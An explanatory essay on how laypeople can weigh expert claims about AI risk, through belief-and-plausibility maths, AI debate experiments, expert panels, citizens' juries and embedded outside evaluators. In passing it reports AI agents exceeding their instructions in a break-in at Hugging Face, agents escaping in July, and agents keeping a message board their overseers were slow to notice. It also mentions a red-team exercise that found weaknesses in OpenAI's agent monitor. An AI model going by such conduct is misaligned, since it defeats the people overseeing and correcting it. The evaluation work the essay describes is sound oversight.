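Belief that a catastrophe will happen and Belief that it won't do not have to add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the jury has 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless, which would not be evidence that he is innocent.

Lohn applies this to the starting estimates in the 22-person study that followed the tournament. Nobody asked the participants for the three parts, but he shows that both groups could in principle have had the same evidence for catastrophe.

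| One possible reading | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Worried participants | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On this reading, the two groups disagree only about how strong the case for safety is and how much they don't know, so debating routes to disaster wouldn't settle their disagreement. In fact the groups gave different reasons for their views, and Lohn infers that they probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe too. But 25% could also mean 25% for catastrophe, 75% against it and no ignorance. A legislator would want to know whether the forecast reflected a measured risk or near-total ignorance, but she couldn't tell from the number alone.

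Lohn combines the views of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The results depend on how the analyst treats the rest of each expert's confidence, which a single number doesn't show.

| How the analyst treats the two statements | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against, and conflict between the experts counts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
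| The rest is evidence against, and the conflict is shared out in proportion (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable (Dempster's rule) | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but both judged the same evidence (logarithmic pooling) | 5.2% | 75% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it combines to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the second row, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the 3% by the remaining 71%, which gives 4.2%. The last row is for experts who aren't independent, and its result, like an average, lies between their individual views.

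Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results, some of them paradoxical, is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that estimating Belief, like estimating probability, is an attempt to measure the unknowable, and that analysts have less practice at estimating Belief. Belief and Plausibility are informative only together. A person who knows nothing about a subject must give almost any claim about it a Plausibility near 100%, so a campaigner could quote that figure to make an unsupported fear sound established. A company could quote a low Belief as if it were evidence of safety.

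Lohn wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two questions are probably the most useful part of the brief for a layperson. Anyone can ask them of Hubinger or LeCun without knowing the mathematics, and an expert who answers only one has left out half of what the listener needs.

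### Deciding with a range

A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on inspections that would halve the chance of an AI accident costing $100 billion. The inspections are worth the money if the chance of the accident is above 2%. Officials should pay for them if their estimated range is 3–12% and shouldn't if it is 0.1–1%, and in either case they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

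A range such as 0.4–12% is difficult because it lies on both sides of the line. The officials can look for evidence that would narrow it, or start with a cheaper, reversible measure. They can also compare the possible mistakes. Paying when the chance is 0.4% wastes about $0.8 billion on average, while refusing when it is 12% gives up about $5 billion. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake would pay. Another official might reasonably object that this method makes the decision depend on the highest estimate, and that somebody can always suggest a higher one.

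Tournament participants showed that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. When they divided imaginary money and researchers between the dangers facing humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one, even though their median probabilities for extinction differed eightfold. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that had so far spent nothing on these dangers, and put nuclear weapons first.

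There are still good reasons to ask experts for a single number. A Brier score can't be calculated without one, and without scores nobody would have found out how badly the superforecasters had underestimated AI. An expert who says "somewhere between 0 and 100%" can never be wrong. Words are worse, since "plausible" could mean 1% to one listener and 60% to another. People who refuse to give a number also imply one when they make a decision. The official who votes against the inspections is acting as if the chance were below 2%, whether or not she has said so. If she states her figure, her colleagues can at least ask where it came from.

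## Panels, debates and independent evaluators

Checking premises, interests, independence and forecasts takes a lot of work, and a layperson may not be able to do it well. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices lack the expertise needed to apply Goldman's five sources of evidence to a lasting dispute. If he is right, novices need institutions to do part of the judging for them.

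### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that the five sources are good signs of reliability, but he doubts that novices can interpret them once a dispute has gone on for years and both sides have competent advocates.

- A well-prepared advocate can give smoother answers than a real expert, so a novice who scores the replies may only be scoring rhetoric.
- Agreement counts for more when experts are independent, but scientists have good reasons to rely on each other. A biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust, for example. Only somebody who knows a field well can say when its members rely on each other too much.
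- Anyone who asks third parties about the experts has to decide which third parties to trust, and is back where she started.
- Each side accuses the other of having distorting interests. Some climate sceptics have financial reasons to mislead people, but climate scientists also need grants and want prestige, and a novice can't easily tell which pressure bends judgement more.
- The track record is often part of the dispute. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

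The next step uses Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing, which means judging questions outside one's expertise. If a brilliant chemist is unreliable on medical questions, a person with no scientific training should be at least as unreliable in deciding which of two doctors is right. Once she realises she formed her belief this way, she has a reason to doubt it.

Levy thinks people use Goldman's signs to extend trust they already have. Fox News viewers and New York Times readers both tend to believe the people their source introduces as experts, and both are responding sensibly to what they have been told. Those who end up wrong about the climate usually started from an unreliable source, and checking more credentials wouldn't have helped them. Levy therefore advises people to "trust well", which he concedes may not be very useful advice.

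Levy's practical proposal is to change people's surroundings instead of their reasoning. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, governments made rules and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges so that strangers could deal with each other more safely. He wants something similar for information. More reliable news sources would reach more people, real experts would be easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-tested claims.

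If an institution decides which sources are reliable, the public still has to decide whether to trust that institution. Levy recognizes the danger that governments, companies or individuals could abuse this power. In the case of AI, the governments and companies best able to build such institutions also have a great deal to gain from particular answers.

He may also be asking too much of the five sources. A sign can shift the odds slightly without settling a dispute, even if readers who use it are right only slightly more often than chance. Levy argues that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. That is plausible for climate change, but much of the evidence about AI is only months old. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in corrected the first accounts of the agents' motives within weeks, and readers could notice the correction without any training.

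His argument is stronger when a layperson wants to decide between Hinton and LeCun. Both have superb credentials and interests that could bias them, and she would have to follow their technical arguments in depth to judge whose are better. She does need help with that, and several types of institution offer some.

### Expert panels

An assessment panel reviews the research for everyone else. The main one for AI produces the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared in February. Bengio chairs the panel, and more than 100 experts contributed to the report. The panel's advisers include people nominated by more than 30 countries and by bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. The writers summarise existing studies and don't recommend particular policies. When experts disagree about a risk, the writers describe the range of opinion rather than combining it into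 a single probability.

The passage on loss of control mentioned at the start combines findings about today's systems with a judgement about the future. A panel is much more useful for assessing the findings than the judgement. Its members can compare test results and throw out bad studies, which a layperson can't do, but they have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else.

A statement's credibility also depends on who signs it. Bengio is known to be worried about AI risk, so his name adds more credibility to a reassuring statement than to an alarming one. Readers can judge any panel this way by looking up what its members said before they joined.

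Panels have weaknesses too. When a hundred contributors have read the same studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be, and a text that all of them can accept may be vaguer than what most of them think. Panels are also slow. The 2026 edition came out five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a reader who relies on it for current facts has to check what has changed.

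### Two advisers instead of one

Levy's first point was that novices can't score a debate between experts. AI researchers have tested a similar claim because they hope people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge.

In 2025, researchers recruited Americans who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and asked them to judge contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. In one arrangement, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. All the advisers were GPT-4o.

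People judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, by 4 to 10 percentage points depending on the subject, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On the COVID-19 claims, the gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics. The gap between the groups could be chance, because the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the benefit depended on prior beliefs (p = 0.13).

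After a debate, people were right about 70% of the COVID-19 claims. If they were equally good at recognising true and false claims, a verdict of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3. Someone who initially thought a claim was 20% likely to be true should then raise that estimate to about 37%. With a single adviser, people were right roughly 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and a new estimate of 27%. A second adviser helps, but a judge who is wrong about three claims in ten shouldn't rely heavily on her verdict.

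An earlier experiment suggests that a second adviser helps because persuasive skill does less harm when someone equally skilled argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about texts. Their accuracy fell as a single adviser became more persuasive, but rose as two opposing debaters did. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

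Tests with AI models as judges have given mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning problems, and debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without the arguments, worked at least as well as debate or a single adviser. The main problem was that judges accepted plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code, logic and mathematics, reports better results for debate, which helped in five of eight pairings of debater and judge, mostly by getting the judge to reject wrong answers.

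These experiments differ from a debate about AI risk in ways that matter:

- The researchers knew the right answers, so they could find out whether debate helped. Nobody can yet do that for a claim about superintelligence.
- The COVID-19 debates had one right side and one wrong side. In a debate between someone who expects near-certain doom and someone who sees no danger, both could be wrong, and that is the situation in which Elasky and Nakasako's judges did badly.
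- Two copies of one model are about equally good at arguing. Two people on a stage usually aren't, and the audience may reward the better speaker.

In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, opponents argued about AI risk itself for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. Debate probably helps most with smaller underlying questions that have answers, such as whether the agents at Hugging Face knew that they were exceeding their instructions. A layperson can approximate a debate by reading the best reply to each article that impresses her and spending about equal time on both.

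### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury or deliberative poll gives ordinary people the time and help they normally lack. Organisers choose participants by lot and survey their opinions. The participants then read briefings, question experts from different sides, and discuss the subject in small groups before answering the survey again.

Such a jury suits value judgements well, because experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicine, or on whether a company should be allowed to take that risk for everyone. The jury's conclusion shows what a cross-section of the public thinks after learning about the question, which can be quite different from what people tell pollsters.

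It is harder to show that a jury has come closer to the truth about a factual question. A change between the two surveys shows that opinions moved, as they did at the Harvard event, but a skilful speaker or a lopsided briefing could produce the same change. Organisers can make improvement easier to detect by including factual questions with known answers, surveying a similar group that doesn't deliberate, and letting rival camps each brief a separate jury. If the two juries end up with similar opinions, the briefings probably didn't determine the result.

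The experiment about the school with the failing water supply suggests that hearing both sides can undo the effect of which side people heard first. But it couldn't show that the final split of opinion was correct, because the question of whether the school should merge had no correct answer.

Juries also depend on their organisers, who choose the experts. If the organisers think that extinction is a fantasy, or that it is the only risk worth discussing, the participants may never hear a good case for the other view. A layperson should check which experts the jury heard before looking at its verdict.

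### Evaluators inside AI companies

Panels, debaters and juries need facts, and many of the important facts about the newest models are held by the companies that make them. Some company leaders have made voluntary commitments to outside evaluation. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

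Outside evaluators tested models before these promises, but with far less access. For its September check of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test the model through the interface that programmers use. It examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic and didn't try to assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic announced the new arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees got desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models, since Anthropic fears leaks to other companies that METR works with. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison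 isn't perfect. One difference is that METR can only publish its findings, while bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the earlier promise. A layperson can compare the two texts without knowing anything about AI.

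METR lists an earlier three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI took a long time to notice its agents' message board, so a reader would want outsiders to do this type of check.

### Who pays the evaluators

Most evaluators are small non-profits, and the companies they examine are among the richest in the world. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money".

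The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, a part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture could lose a partner if Faculty's report is harsh, so a mild report from Faculty is weaker evidence than a mild one from an organisation with no business to lose, though this doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

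Refusing AI companies' money makes evaluators only partly independent. METR's check of Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to test its models again. Charitable funders can have interests too, as described in the earlier section on experts' incentives. A willing government could make evaluators less dependent on both companies and charities by taxing AI companies to fund evaluations and having a public body choose the evaluators.

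### Who decides what the public reads

Access and money matter less if the company can rewrite the findings. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

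The example of the mechanic and the gearbox can show why these details matter. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safeguards have a 20% chance of containing a serious fault. An evaluator as accurate as the honest mechanic reports 80% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of sound safeguards.

| What the company may do | What the reader sees | Her new estimate of a fault |
|---|---|---|
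| It can't change the findings | A report that finds no fault | 5% |
| It softens half of the alarming reports until they sound reassuring | A report that finds no fault | 14% |
| It blocks every alarming report | No report | 67% |

Editing makes a favorable report less trustworthy, but blocking doesn't, because a published report that finds no fault would still lower her estimate to 5%. Blocking makes the absence of a report suspicious, but only if she knows that an evaluation took place. (Real companies might also block a report to protect a trade secret, so her estimate when no report appears should be below 67%.) A public announcement before each evaluation begins would therefore be valuable, even if it said only who was examining what.

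METR's agreement for its embedded team is closer to the first row. According to Clubic, Anthropic has no veto and can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

Another METR review shows how much such cuts can matter. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October under an arrangement that predated the promise to embed evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in that work, but with great uncertainty.

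METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

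His reason may be good, but the reader still has to take METR's word. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. However, the conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, so its publication is some evidence that METR was free to state its findings, though not that the figure of two is right.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they can ask whether a company's agreement with its evaluators protects staff who answer the evaluators'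 questions.

Even a well-paid evaluator with full access and freedom to publish would be limited by what tests can show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when the subject is many agents working together, like those that escaped in July, rather than one model. An evaluator can report that a model behaved well in some tests, but predicting that it will behave well elsewhere requires a further assumption.

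### What a layperson can check

Levy is probably right that a layperson can't tell whether METR read Anthropic's data correctly. But she can look up several facts about any panel, jury or evaluator, and none of them requires her to settle a technical question:

- She can find out who pays for the work and whether the payer has other business with the people who do it. A body that doesn't disclose this deserves less trust than one that discloses an awkward answer.
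- The report should say who had the last word on its text. METR's summary on Opus 5.5 states that METR wrote the draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version.
- It should also say what the evaluators could not see, how long they had, and whether anybody removed evidence that mattered to the conclusions.
- A panel or jury should publish its members and witnesses. If everybody on the list had already taken the same side in public, their agreement adds little.
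- She can search for a conclusion that was unwelcome to whoever paid for the work or allowed it. If a body has examined a company ten times and never embarrassed it, either the company is very good or the body isn't free, and a reader can't tell which.
- She can come back after six months to see whether the company fixed what the evaluators found, and whether they were allowed in again.
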